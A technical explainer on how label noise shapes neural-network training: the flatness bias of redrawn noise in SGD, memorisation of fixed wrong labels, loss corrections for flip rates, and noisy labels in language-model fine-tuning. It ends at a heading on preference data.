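Suppose training starts at x = 2 and y = 0.5, where the imbalance is 3.75 and the curvature is 4.25. Without noise, ρ is zero and the parameters don't move. If a = 0.1 and the first error is 0.3, the parameters move to 2.015 and 0.56, the output rises to 1.13, and the imbalance falls to 3.7466. If the first error is −0.3 instead, the parameters move to 1.985 and 0.44, the output falls to 0.87, and the imbalance again falls to 3.7466. Later steps bring the output back towards 1, but they don't restore the lost imbalance.

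For σ = 0.3, the variance of ρ determines the average rate at which the imbalance falls. This variance is slightly larger than σ² because the output fluctuates as well as the target. For small noise, it is σ²/(1 − aλ/2), where λ is the curvature, so the imbalance falls by 0.114 per cent per step at first and by about 0.1 per cent later. The table tracks the perfect fit around which the parameters fluctuate.

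| Steps, approximately | x | y | Imbalance x² − y² | Curvature x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 640 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 1.88 | 2.74 |
| 1,320 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.21 |
| 2,010 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 2.05 |

The imbalance halves every 600 to 700 steps, and the curvature approaches 2. Hofmann gives the rate of decline per step near balance as a²σ²/(1 − a), for learning rates below 1 and small noise. His simulations, with noise levels between 0.01 and 0.08, agreed closely with the formula over the learning rates he plotted.

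The formula becomes infinite at a = 1, where even the flattest fit is unstable. Hofmann derives a separate approximation near this point, which gives a rate of about 0.676σ at a = 1. At the simulated point nearest a = 1, the rate was 35 per cent above the prediction at the highest noise level and within about 1 per cent of it at the lowest. He hasn't proved that the approximation holds for the original training steps, so the evidence for it comes from the simulations.

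### Why the drift leads towards low curvature

A similar argument works for larger models. With learning rate η and batch size B, redrawn label errors give the parameters a variance of about ησ²/(2B) in every curved direction near a perfect fit, which raises the average loss by half that variance times the curvature. Adding up all the directions gives (ησ²/4B) tr H, where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures. Training then behaves roughly as if its loss were

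L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (ησ²/4B) tr H(θ)

The first term is zero at every perfect fit, so the second determines the direction of the drift. In the two-parameter example, tr H is x² + y².

Blanc and colleagues identified this penalty in 2020. They proved that label noise drives training away from a perfect fit unless the penalty's slope along the set of perfect fits is zero there. But their proof covers a movement of only η^0.4, where the learning rate η is so small that the model's predictions hardly change. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long runs by repeating a local argument from one reference point to the next. The argument is difficult in nearly flat directions, where the spread takes too long to settle, but they showed that these directions contribute little error.

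The theorem requires a smooth model, a learning rate safely below the point of instability, and a loss that isn't too flat near its minima. Training must also start close to a perfect fit. Under these conditions, training comes near a stationary point of the penalised loss, where the slope is zero, within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required precision. This point need not be the flattest fit available, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training stays near it.

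For larger learning rates, each curvature λ contributes −(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2) to the penalty instead of λ/4. At η = 0.1, a curvature of 10 contributes 3.5 instead of 2.5, and a curvature of 19 contributes 15 instead of 4.75. As the largest curvature approaches the stability limit of 2/η, its contribution dominates the penalty. Applying this formula to the two-parameter model gives exactly Hofmann's rate, a²σ²/(1 − a). Continuous-time analyses miss the factor 1/(1 − a), as Hofmann notes, but the 2021 formula already implied it.

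Li, Wang and Arora studied the limit of very small learning rates, assuming that the perfect fits form a smooth surface and that training starts near it. Shalova and colleagues recount that, in this limit, the random part of the motion along the surface disappears and the parameters follow a smooth path that decreases tr H. This movement takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, which is about 1,100 for the values in the table and a hundred times as many if the learning rate is ten times smaller.

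Damian and colleagues tested the theory by starting an image classifier at two deliberately poor solutions, both of which classified every training image correctly. The classifier was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They reached one starting point by training on all the data at every step, which gave a test accuracy of 76 per cent. They reached the other by making the network memorise random labels and then training it on the true ones, which gave 48 per cent. Ordinary SGD has almost no gradient to follow at such points.

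Training then continued with each label changed at random with probability 0.2 at every step. From the first starting point, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within one percentage point. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose, and higher learning rates had a stronger effect. The results are medians of three runs. They show that label noise can improve a bad fit, but because curvature and accuracy changed together during training, they don't show that lower curvature caused the improvement.

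### Dropout and sampling noise

Many networks train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Shalova and colleagues prove that dropout can move a model along its perfect fits in about 1/(ησ²) steps, where η is the learning rate. This is faster than label noise by a factor of 1/η, or a thousandfold at a learning rate of 0.001. For dropout, σ² measures how strongly the switching disturbs the units, so the comparison is about how the two effects scale with the learning rate, not their size at an equal level of damage.

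The difference comes from how each kind of noise changes the average loss. Independent errors in the target add only a constant to the average squared loss, as the expansion of (f − y − ξ)² showed, so label noise acts indirectly, through the fluctuations it causes in the parameters. Dropout adds a term that depends on the parameters, so the gradient of that term affects training directly.

A faster effect doesn't necessarily favour the same solution as a slower one. DropConnect, a variant of dropout that removes single parameters instead of whole units, favours fits whose loss rises least when each parameter is removed in turn. In the two-parameter model, removing either x or y gives an output of 0 and a loss of ½ at both (2, 0.5) and (1, 1). DropConnect therefore favours neither point on its faster time scale, whereas label noise moves the parameters steadily towards (1, 1).

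Sampling noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so it has to influence the choice on the way there. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* works this out for a simple nonlinear regression model, using a continuous-time version of SGD. Gradient descent in this model finds sparser solutions, with more coefficients near zero, when its starting parameters are smaller. Sampling noise has the same effect as shrinking the starting parameters by a factor of

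exp(−2γhᵢS)

for parameter i, where γ is the learning rate, hᵢ the mean square of the corresponding input and S the training loss added up over the whole run. A run whose loss falls slowly therefore ends with a sparser solution. In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 coefficients and only 5 non-zero ones in the true rule, SGD gave lower validation error than gradient descent for a range of starting sizes.

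For a general pattern of noise, the penalty depends on the local noise as well as the loss, and it can change as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that noise always lowers a fixed measure of curvature. They construct an example in which SGD with sampling noise cycles forever.

### Recovering a sparse rule

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, give a case in which label noise provably finds the right solution and Gaussian noise added to the parameters does not. Their model is

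f = v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + … + v_d²x_d

where the x's are now inputs and the v's are parameters. The true rule uses only r of the d inputs, and there are far fewer examples than parameters. Many combinations of coefficients therefore fit the examples, most of them using inputs that have no bearing on the target.

The slope of the output with respect to vᵢ is 2vᵢxᵢ, so a target error moves each parameter in proportion to its current size. Apart from the effect of the loss, each step multiplies vᵢ by 1 plus or minus a random amount. A 10 per cent rise and a 10 per cent fall together leave 99 per cent of the original value, so parameters that are not needed to fit the data shrink towards zero. The loss keeps the parameters used by the true rule from shrinking in the same way, because that would worsen the fit.

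HaoChen and colleagues prove that, from an arbitrarily large starting point, label-noise SGD recovers every coefficient to any chosen precision with probability at least 0.9. The number of examples has to grow roughly as r². The proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs, true parameters equal to 0 or 1, and a learning rate that falls in three stages. The last stage removes most of the remaining spread.

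The theorem also requires extremely large errors. The noise must grow as τ²d², where τ is the starting size of the parameters and d is their number. With 100 parameters starting at 1, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while targets produced by a rule with a few coefficients of 1 are a few units in size. The theorem shows that noise alone can select a sparse rule, but it is not a guide to choosing a noise level.

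Spherical Gaussian noise perturbs all parameters with equal strength, whatever their size. Because the noise does not weaken as a parameter approaches zero, nothing keeps unneeded parameters there. The Gaussian distribution does not cause this failure, since Hofmann's target errors are Gaussian too.

With small steps, Gaussian noise would normally lead the parameters to a Boltzmann distribution. HaoChen and colleagues prove that no such distribution exists when the true coefficients are all zero and there are at most a third as many examples as parameters. The region of low loss extends so far outwards that its total weight is infinite, so the parameters never settle into a stable distribution. In their simulation with 100 parameters, even the best strength of Gaussian noise they found gave worse solutions than label noise or sampling noise, and the parameters eventually diverged.

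The image classifier VGG19 showed a similar difference when trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image categories. Large batches usually hurt accuracy in this setting. Adding label noise improved large-batch accuracy by about 15 per cent, enough to match small-batch training, while tuned Gaussian noise improved it by about 2 per cent.

### When the signal is weak

Label noise can also help by preventing a perfect fit. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs made of two patches. One contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the correct class, and the other contains random numbers unrelated to the class. When the pattern is weak and the inputs have very many dimensions, a network can fit the training set by memorising the random patches.

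They prove that ordinary gradient descent does this. Its training loss can become arbitrarily small while its test error stays at least 0.24. If training randomly flips a small proportion of the labels at each step, the training loss never becomes small, but at a suitable stopping time the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the number of dimensions in a patch, n is the number of examples and C is a constant. The bound is useful only when d is much larger than n², which means well over 10,000 dimensions for 100 examples.

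The flips limit how strongly the network can memorise the random patch in any one example, because they repeatedly push it to reverse what it has learned about that example. The real pattern occurs in every example, so its contribution keeps growing. Reaching low test error this way takes more steps than gradient descent needs to reach low training loss.

The proof covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. Huang and colleagues also tested a larger network on a subset of CIFAR-10, adding increasing amounts of noise to the fine detail of the images. Training with label flips gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent, and the gap widened as the images became noisier. Their explanation does not involve curvature, so better accuracy under label noise is not by itself evidence that flat solutions generalise better.

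### Does a flatter fit generalise better?

In the two-parameter model, flatness has no connection with generalisation, because every pair with xy = 1 computes the same function. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01) make identical predictions, although their curvatures are 2, 4.25 and about 10,000.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues turned this observation into a general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones as they are. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. Rescaling can therefore make a network that generalises well arbitrarily sharp without making it generalise any worse.

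This rules out raw curvature as a universal measure of quality, but it doesn't show what happens in training. Label noise removes this kind of needless sharpness, for example by moving (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1). A fairer comparison would use the flattest version of each function, or a measure of sharpness that accounts for the size of the parameters. Damian and colleagues also connect their penalty to a bound on generalisation error, but the bound includes the size of the parameters and the margin by which the network classifies its examples correctly. They call the argument informal because it leaves out higher-order terms.

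A more serious difficulty is that the flattest function depends on how the designer sets up the model. Suppose HaoChen and colleagues' model has two inputs and is trained on a single example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. The rules "twice the first input" and "the second input" both fit this example. With the loss ½(f − y)², the trace of the Hessian is 8 for the first rule and 16 for the second, so label noise favours the first, even if the second is the true rule.

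Now suppose someone records the second input in units four times as large, so that its value is 0.5 instead of 2. The second rule becomes "four times the second input", which makes the same predictions as before, but its trace falls to 4. Label noise then favours the second rule, even though only the units have changed.

In the sparse-recovery theorem, by contrast, all inputs have the same scale and the true rule has few coefficients. The trace, averaged over inputs, is then proportional to the sum of the coefficients vᵢ², and keeping this sum small is a standard way to find sparse rules. Flatness helps here because the model's design makes the right kind of rule flat. HaoChen and colleagues point out that merely avoiding sharp minima wouldn't be enough even in this model, because many bad fits have moderate curvature.

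Wen, Li and Ma reached a similarly mixed result for two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness to Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). In one setting, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In a second, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and training methods designed to find flat solutions also generalise poorly. In a third, some of the flattest solutions again fail on new data, but the methods still find solutions that generalise, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

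The experimental evidence is divided too. HaoChen and colleagues cite two studies of large batches. Keskar and colleagues (2016) linked them to sharp minima and poor generalisation, while Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found that longer training with more noise removed most of the disadvantage. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 image networks and found that measures based on sharpness were among the best.

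Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found much less favourable results with newer models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They used measures designed to withstand the rescaling objection and tested image and language models, including transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It often correlated instead with training choices such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some settings and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper models did better on data that differed from the training set.

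The case that redrawn label noise favours low curvature near a perfect fit is therefore much stronger than the case that low curvature improves predictions. For a new model, a rise in test accuracy would be better evidence of a benefit than a fall in the trace.

### How much noise is too much?

Even moderate noise moves the two-parameter model slightly away from a perfect fit. Near balance, the average output is about 1 − aσ²/(2(1 − a)), which is 0.995 for a = 0.1 and σ = 0.3. The output falls short even though the error in the target averages zero, because parameter fluctuations affect the curved loss unevenly. The shortfall grows with the square of the noise, reaching about 6 per cent at σ = 1 with the same a.

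Much stronger noise can make the model collapse. When x and y are equal and close to zero, ρ is about −1 − ξ, so each step multiplies both parameters by roughly 1 + a + aξ. With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, they typically grow by about 10 per cent per step. With σ = 5 the average multiplier is still 1.1, but the falls outweigh the rises as the multipliers compound, and the parameters typically shrink by about 5 per cent per step. They tend to stay near zero, where the model outputs 0 although the target averages 1. The same shrinking removes unneeded coefficients in the sparse model, but here it removes the only parameters the model can use to fit the target.

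Large errors can do lasting damage in other ways. Hofmann shows that a step increases the imbalance if |aρ| exceeds √2, and Gaussian errors are occasionally that large. If the first parameter feeds a ReLU unit, a large error can push that parameter below zero. The unit then outputs zero and its gradient vanishes, so the noise cannot revive it. Such events are rare when the noise is weak and the learning rate is well below the level at which units start to die without noise.

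Flipping labels has a more obvious limit. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, flipping each label with probability p changes the average target from y to (1 − 2p)y. At p = 0.2 the model learns to be about 80 per cent confident in the right class, so it still makes the correct decision. At p = 0.5 the labels contain no information, yet the pressure towards flatness is greatest, because for the usual logistic loss Damian and colleagues' formula gives a noise variance of p(1 − p), which is largest there. Huang and colleagues' theorem accordingly requires the flip rate to stay below a small constant, but it doesn't give a value that practitioners could use.

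## What does a model learn when wrong labels stay in the data?

A permanently wrong label pushes the model in the same direction each time the example repeats during training. A large enough model can learn each of these errors individually, because they do not partly cancel over repeated passes as they would if they were randomly redrawn each time. With unlimited data, no example would repeat, so this could not happen. Fixed and redrawn errors would then have the same effect, and the outcome would depend only on how often each label occurs for each kind of input.

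### The best predictor under wrong labels

For a given input, squared loss is lowest at the mean of the recorded targets, so errors that average to zero don't change the best prediction. Absolute loss, |f − y|, is lowest at the median, because its slope is the share of targets below the prediction f minus the share above it.

Neither squared loss nor absolute loss is safer in general. Suppose the correct target is 5. If the recorded value is 9 one time in five and 4 otherwise, the mean is 5 and the median is 4, so squared loss gives the right answer. If the recorded value is 15 one time in five and 5 otherwise, the mean is 7 and the median is 5, so absolute loss gives the right answer.

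In classification, cross-entropy leads to probabilities. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, show that a sufficiently flexible model minimises the expected loss by giving each class its true probability. With wrong labels, the same argument gives the probability of each recorded label. Let p be the chance that an input is truly positive, ρ₊ the share of positives marked negative, and ρ₋ the share of negatives marked positive. The model then learns

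q = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p)

| True probability p | Learned q, 20% flips both ways | Learned q, 40% of positives marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Equal flip rates below one half pull every probability towards 0.5 but not past it, so the model's decisions stay the same. Missing positives, such as those left when someone tags only some of the objects in a photograph, do change decisions. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats them as a special case of flips whose rate depends on the class. If 40 per cent of positives are missing, the model learns 0.6p instead of the true probability p, and gives a positive answer only when p exceeds 0.83. An input with a 75 per cent chance of being positive gets 0.45 and a negative answer.

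*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the general formula for the boundary, p = (½ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). More data cannot move the boundary back, but in this example the model still ranks inputs in the right order, so lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 restores the correct boundary. Weighting errors on recorded positives by 0.7 and errors on recorded negatives by 0.3 during training has the same effect.

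With more than two classes, the effect of wrong labels depends on how they are spread across the classes. If random classes replace 80 per cent of the labels in a balanced ten-class data set, about 28 per cent of the examples in each class still have the correct label and 8 per cent have each wrong one, so the best predictor still chooses correctly. If every mislabelled dog is labelled a cat, the best predictor calls dogs cats once more than half of them are mislabelled.

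### Can a network memorise random labels?

Real data sets are finite, and a model can often lower its training loss further by fitting individual labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image classifiers without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on the test set, about the level of guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent.

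On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Zhang and colleagues observed that the network began to fit the random labels after several passes through the data, because each image kept the same label on every pass. When they randomised only some of the labels in CIFAR-10, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels increased.

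These results undermined the usual explanation of why networks generalise. Classical theory predicts good performance on new data when a model is too simple to fit random labels, but these networks could fit them. Penalising large weights or using dropout didn't generally prevent memorisation, although one network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when trained with a weight penalty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the puzzle in much the same terms, as a learning algorithm that generalises well on real data even though its model class is not simple.

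### Correct patterns come first

A network that can memorise its whole training set still learns some examples faster than others. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after randomising 20 to 80 per cent of the labels. Accuracy on separate validation images peaked before the networks had fitted their training sets, then fell as they fitted the remaining labels. They also trained 100 networks from different starting points, each for a single pass through the data. With real data, the networks consistently got many of the same examples right, which suggests that those examples follow patterns that are quick to learn. With random labels, examples differed much less in how often the networks got them right.

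The order follows from the cross-entropy gradient, where each example pulls on the model in proportion to the gap between its recorded label and the predicted probability. Suppose 100 similar images all belong to one of two classes, but only 80 are labeled correctly. At the start, the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the correct labels pull with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the wrong ones pull the other way with 20 × 0.5 = 10. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8, both totals are 16 and they cancel.

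A model that could use only what the images have in common would stop at the answer for unlimited data. A larger model can also use details unique to each image. At that answer, each wrong label produces a gradient four times as large as each correct one does. No other image's label counteracts this gradient on the details unique to the mislabelled image, so the larger model gradually memorises the wrong label.

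In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) prove that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. Their theorem covers two tightly clustered classes and inputs with somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples first rises, but the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. A ResNet-34 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of labels flipped also first predicted the true class for many mislabelled training images, then switched to their wrong labels.

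One remedy is to stop training before the model starts to fit the wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that this works when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, under assumptions about the structure of the data. Gradient descent fits only the correct labels while the parameters stay near their starting values. To fit the wrong ones, it has to move the parameters much further and take many more steps.

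The validation labels used to decide when to stop training may also contain errors. With two classes and 20 per cent of labels flipped in both directions, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores 74 per cent, and one with 80 per cent scores 68, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. With missing positives, the validation score is also highest with the boundary at 0.83, so it cannot reveal the shift. Stopping early can also prevent the model from learning unusual examples with correct labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports evidence that memorising such examples improves accuracy.

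### When do memorised errors do harm?

A small linear model can fit wrong labels perfectly and still classify new inputs correctly. Suppose each of ten training inputs has a shared feature, which is +1 or −1 according to the true class, and a private feature of size 1 that no other input has. The targets are also +1 or −1, and two of them are wrong. Under squared loss, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this fit, the shared feature has a weight of 0.55. The private features make up the difference between the shared feature's contribution and each target, with weights of size 0.45 for correct labels and 1.55 for wrong ones. A new input has none of the private features, so its prediction depends only on the shared feature, which gives the correct class.

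Wrong labels cause errors on new inputs that resemble a mislabelled example. If an input of the same true class has slightly more than 0.35 of that example's private feature, the model's answer reverses. If all ten labels had been correct, the shared weight would have been 0.91 and the private weights only 0.09 in size, so reversing an answer through any one private feature would have taken a change of more than 10.

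Memorising wrong labels can reduce a model's adversarial robustness, its resistance to small input changes chosen to cause mistakes, without changing its ordinary test accuracy. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting uniformly random label errors guarantees this vulnerability once the training set is large enough. Intuitively, as the training set grows, more inputs lie close to a mislabelled example. In the paper's experiments, naturally occurring label errors reduced robustness less than uniform ones.

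Training for robustness discourages memorisation but also lowers accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), stronger robust training reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean training data from 99.98 to 86.03 per cent and its test accuracy from 95.25 to 81.62 per cent. The paper attributes part of the fall to the network no longer memorising some label errors.

Ordinary accuracy also falls when new inputs share details that the model memorised. An extreme case is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If 20 per cent of the training labels are wrong, it misclassifies about 20 per cent of new inputs, even when the classes are perfectly distinct.

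Deep networks fall between these extremes. Liu and colleagues list test accuracies for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 of 87, 82, 74 and 54 per cent when random classes replace 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the labels. The best predictor would make the same decisions at all four noise levels, so the decline comes from having limited data. Liu and colleagues' own training method resists memorisation by rewarding agreement with a running average of the network's earlier predictions. It raised the last figure to 74 per cent with the same network, so much of the decline comes from memorisation.

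Wrong labels also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the frequency of correct answers. Before the model memorises the wrong labels, training on labels flipped at equal rates makes it underconfident. Memorisation raises its confidence, because a training loss near zero requires a probability near one for every recorded label, right or wrong. The model may then be overconfident on new inputs, depending on how much the memorised labels affect its predictions for them.

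Training on class probabilities instead of single labels avoids much of this conflict, because a model can match them without being more certain than the data justify. Morad and colleagues obtained such probabilities from a larger model, called the teacher. Models trained with better-calibrated teachers were up to 4.27 per cent more accurate than models trained with ordinary teachers. The benefit shrinks as the teacher's estimates become less accurate.

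### Wrong labels in language models

Experiments on small language models show that a model can memorise errors and still reason correctly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them with wrong answers. After 4,000 steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps. By the end, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still solved nearly all new additions.

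Du and colleagues examined the network's internal states for the additions whose wrong answers it had memorised. At the second layer, they could read off the correct first digit in about 50 per cent of cases and the memorised one in about 10 per cent. At the third layer, they could read off the correct digit in about 0 per cent of cases and the memorised one in about 100 per cent. The network evidently computes much of the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one. They obtained similar results when 2 and 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, but they expect generalisation to fail at higher rates. They also caution that networks do not always generalise before they memorise.

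Much higher error rates do serious damage in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model for a particular task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared three models on classifying business reviews, answering questions and translating, testing each on clean data. The table leaves out GPT-2's results on question answering and translation, where it did poorly even with correct labels. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

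| Task and measure | Model | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Positive or negative review, accuracy | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Positive or negative review, accuracy | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, F1 | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
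| Question answering, F1 | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Flipping fewer than half of the review labels would not change the best predictor's decisions, yet Qwen2's accuracy on the reviews fell almost to the level of guessing. Translation scores barely moved, possibly because the wrong translations were unrelated sentences, so there was no single wrong answer for the model to learn in place of the right one. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers in question answering were also random and those scores fell sharply.

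Some of the figures are erratic, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30 per cent wrong labels than with none, and its question-answering score fell to 52 before recovering to 74. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The contrast between wrong labels and input errors is clearer, since spelling and grammar mistakes in the input usually had little effect.

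Wrong labels can harm a model even in a single training pass. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on a question-answering benchmark where both already scored over 80 per cent. After one pass with a small amount of label noise, performance collapsed under the usual loss, −log p, but not under −p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer.

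The two losses respond very differently to labels that the model gives low probability. If the model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.01, the pull on that label's score is 1 − p = 0.99 under −log p, but only p(1 − p) = 0.0099 under −p. Such labels therefore have little effect on training under −p. This helps when the model is usually right, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the model considers unlikely. With unlimited data, −p is lowest on average when the model puts all the probability on the most common recorded label, much as absolute loss is lowest at the median. Training with −p therefore leaves the boundary for missing positives at 0.83.

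### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

If the flip rates are known, the loss itself can compensate for them. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the model's losses on an input when the label is positive or negative. Natarajan and colleagues look for replacement losses, ℓ̃₊ and ℓ̃₋, whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true label. For a true positive and a true negative, this requires

(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃₊ + ρ₊ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₊

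ρ₋ℓ̃₊ + (1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₋

Solving the two equations gives

ℓ̃₊ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃₋ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

When 40 per cent of positives are missing and negatives are always correct, these become ℓ̃₊ = (ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋)/0.6 and ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₋. An input with true probability p has a positive label with probability 0.6p, so its expected corrected loss is

0.6p × (ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋)/0.6 + (1 − 0.6p)ℓ₋ = pℓ₊ + (1 − p)ℓ₋

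The right-hand side is the expected loss with correct labels. For p = 0.75, the model now learns 0.75 instead of 0.45, and the boundary returns to 0.5. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to many classes by arranging the flip rates in a matrix and multiplying the losses by its inverse. Some corrections for automatic checkers use similar arithmetic.

The correction makes the loss more variable because it widens the gap between the losses for a positive and a negative label by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). This factor is 1.7 for the missing positives, 5 for 40 per cent flips in both directions and 50 for 49 per cent flips. Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the error from limited data contains a similar factor, and under that bound, offsetting a factor of 5 takes roughly 25 times as many examples. In their experiments on a heart-disease data set with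 only 270 cases, the corrected loss gave 83 per cent accuracy with 20 per cent flips and 57 per cent with 40 per cent flips.

Memorisation causes a further problem because the corrected loss can be negative. For a recorded positive, it is already −0.44 at a predicted probability of 0.75, and with cross-entropy it falls without limit as the probability approaches one. The corrected loss is right on average for any fixed model, but a network that can fit each example separately may reduce its training loss by making these terms more negative. Natarajan and colleagues' bound does not rule this out for large networks, because it is informative only for models that cannot fit random labels.

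### When the flip rates are unknown or uneven

The error rates are rarely known in practice, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck of methods that need them. Using 20 per cent when the true rate of missing positives is 40 per cent would leave the boundary at p = 0.67, about halfway back from 0.83 to 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues found their method fairly robust to misstated rates on six small data sets. Where they didn't supply the rates, they chose the values that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy data. This can work when both classes are flipped at the same rate, but with missing positives, the wrong boundary gets higher accuracy on noisy labels, so choosing rates this way would tend to undo the correction.

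Another approach is to estimate the missing rate from the model's highest probabilities. If some inputs are certainly positive and the model never gives a probability above 0.6, 40 per cent of the positive labels are probably missing. Without such inputs, we cannot tell from the data whether 40 per cent of those labels are missing or no input has more than a 60 per cent chance of being positive.

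Estimating the flip rates becomes harder with more classes. Liu and colleagues' comparison includes a related correction that applies the flip rates to the model's predictions. With 40 per cent random labels, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82 to 83 per cent and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48 to 31 per cent. A matrix for 100 classes has 9,900 flip rates, so poor estimates are a plausible cause of the drop.

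A single set of error rates also fails when errors depend on the input. Suppose annotators miss 10 per cent of easy positives and 70 per cent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If p is the true probability that an input is positive, correcting for the average miss rate of 40 per cent makes the model learn 1.5p for easy inputs (up to a limit of 1) and 0.5p for hard ones. It then labels easy inputs positive whenever p exceeds 0.33, and never gives a hard input a probability above 0.5. Without any correction, the boundary for easy inputs would have been 0.56, much closer to the correct value of 0.5.

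The formula still works if the flip rates for each input are known. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives this version, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) also lets the rates in the correction vary by input. Estimating rates for each input is much harder than estimating two averages, and Natarajan and colleagues left errors that depend on the input to future work. Such errors also matter for language models. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label noise but deteriorated substantially under realistic, input-dependent errors.

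## How do errors in human preferences change a model trained on them?

Much of the human feedback for language models consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A mistaken choice is a wrong label, but it can do harm where a classifier's wrong labels would not. If labels in both classes are flipped at the same rate, and that rate is below one half, a well-trained classifier still makes the same decisions. In preference training, the strength of a preference determines how often the model gives each response, so errors that only weaken a preference still change the model's behavior.

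### From choices to rewards to a policy

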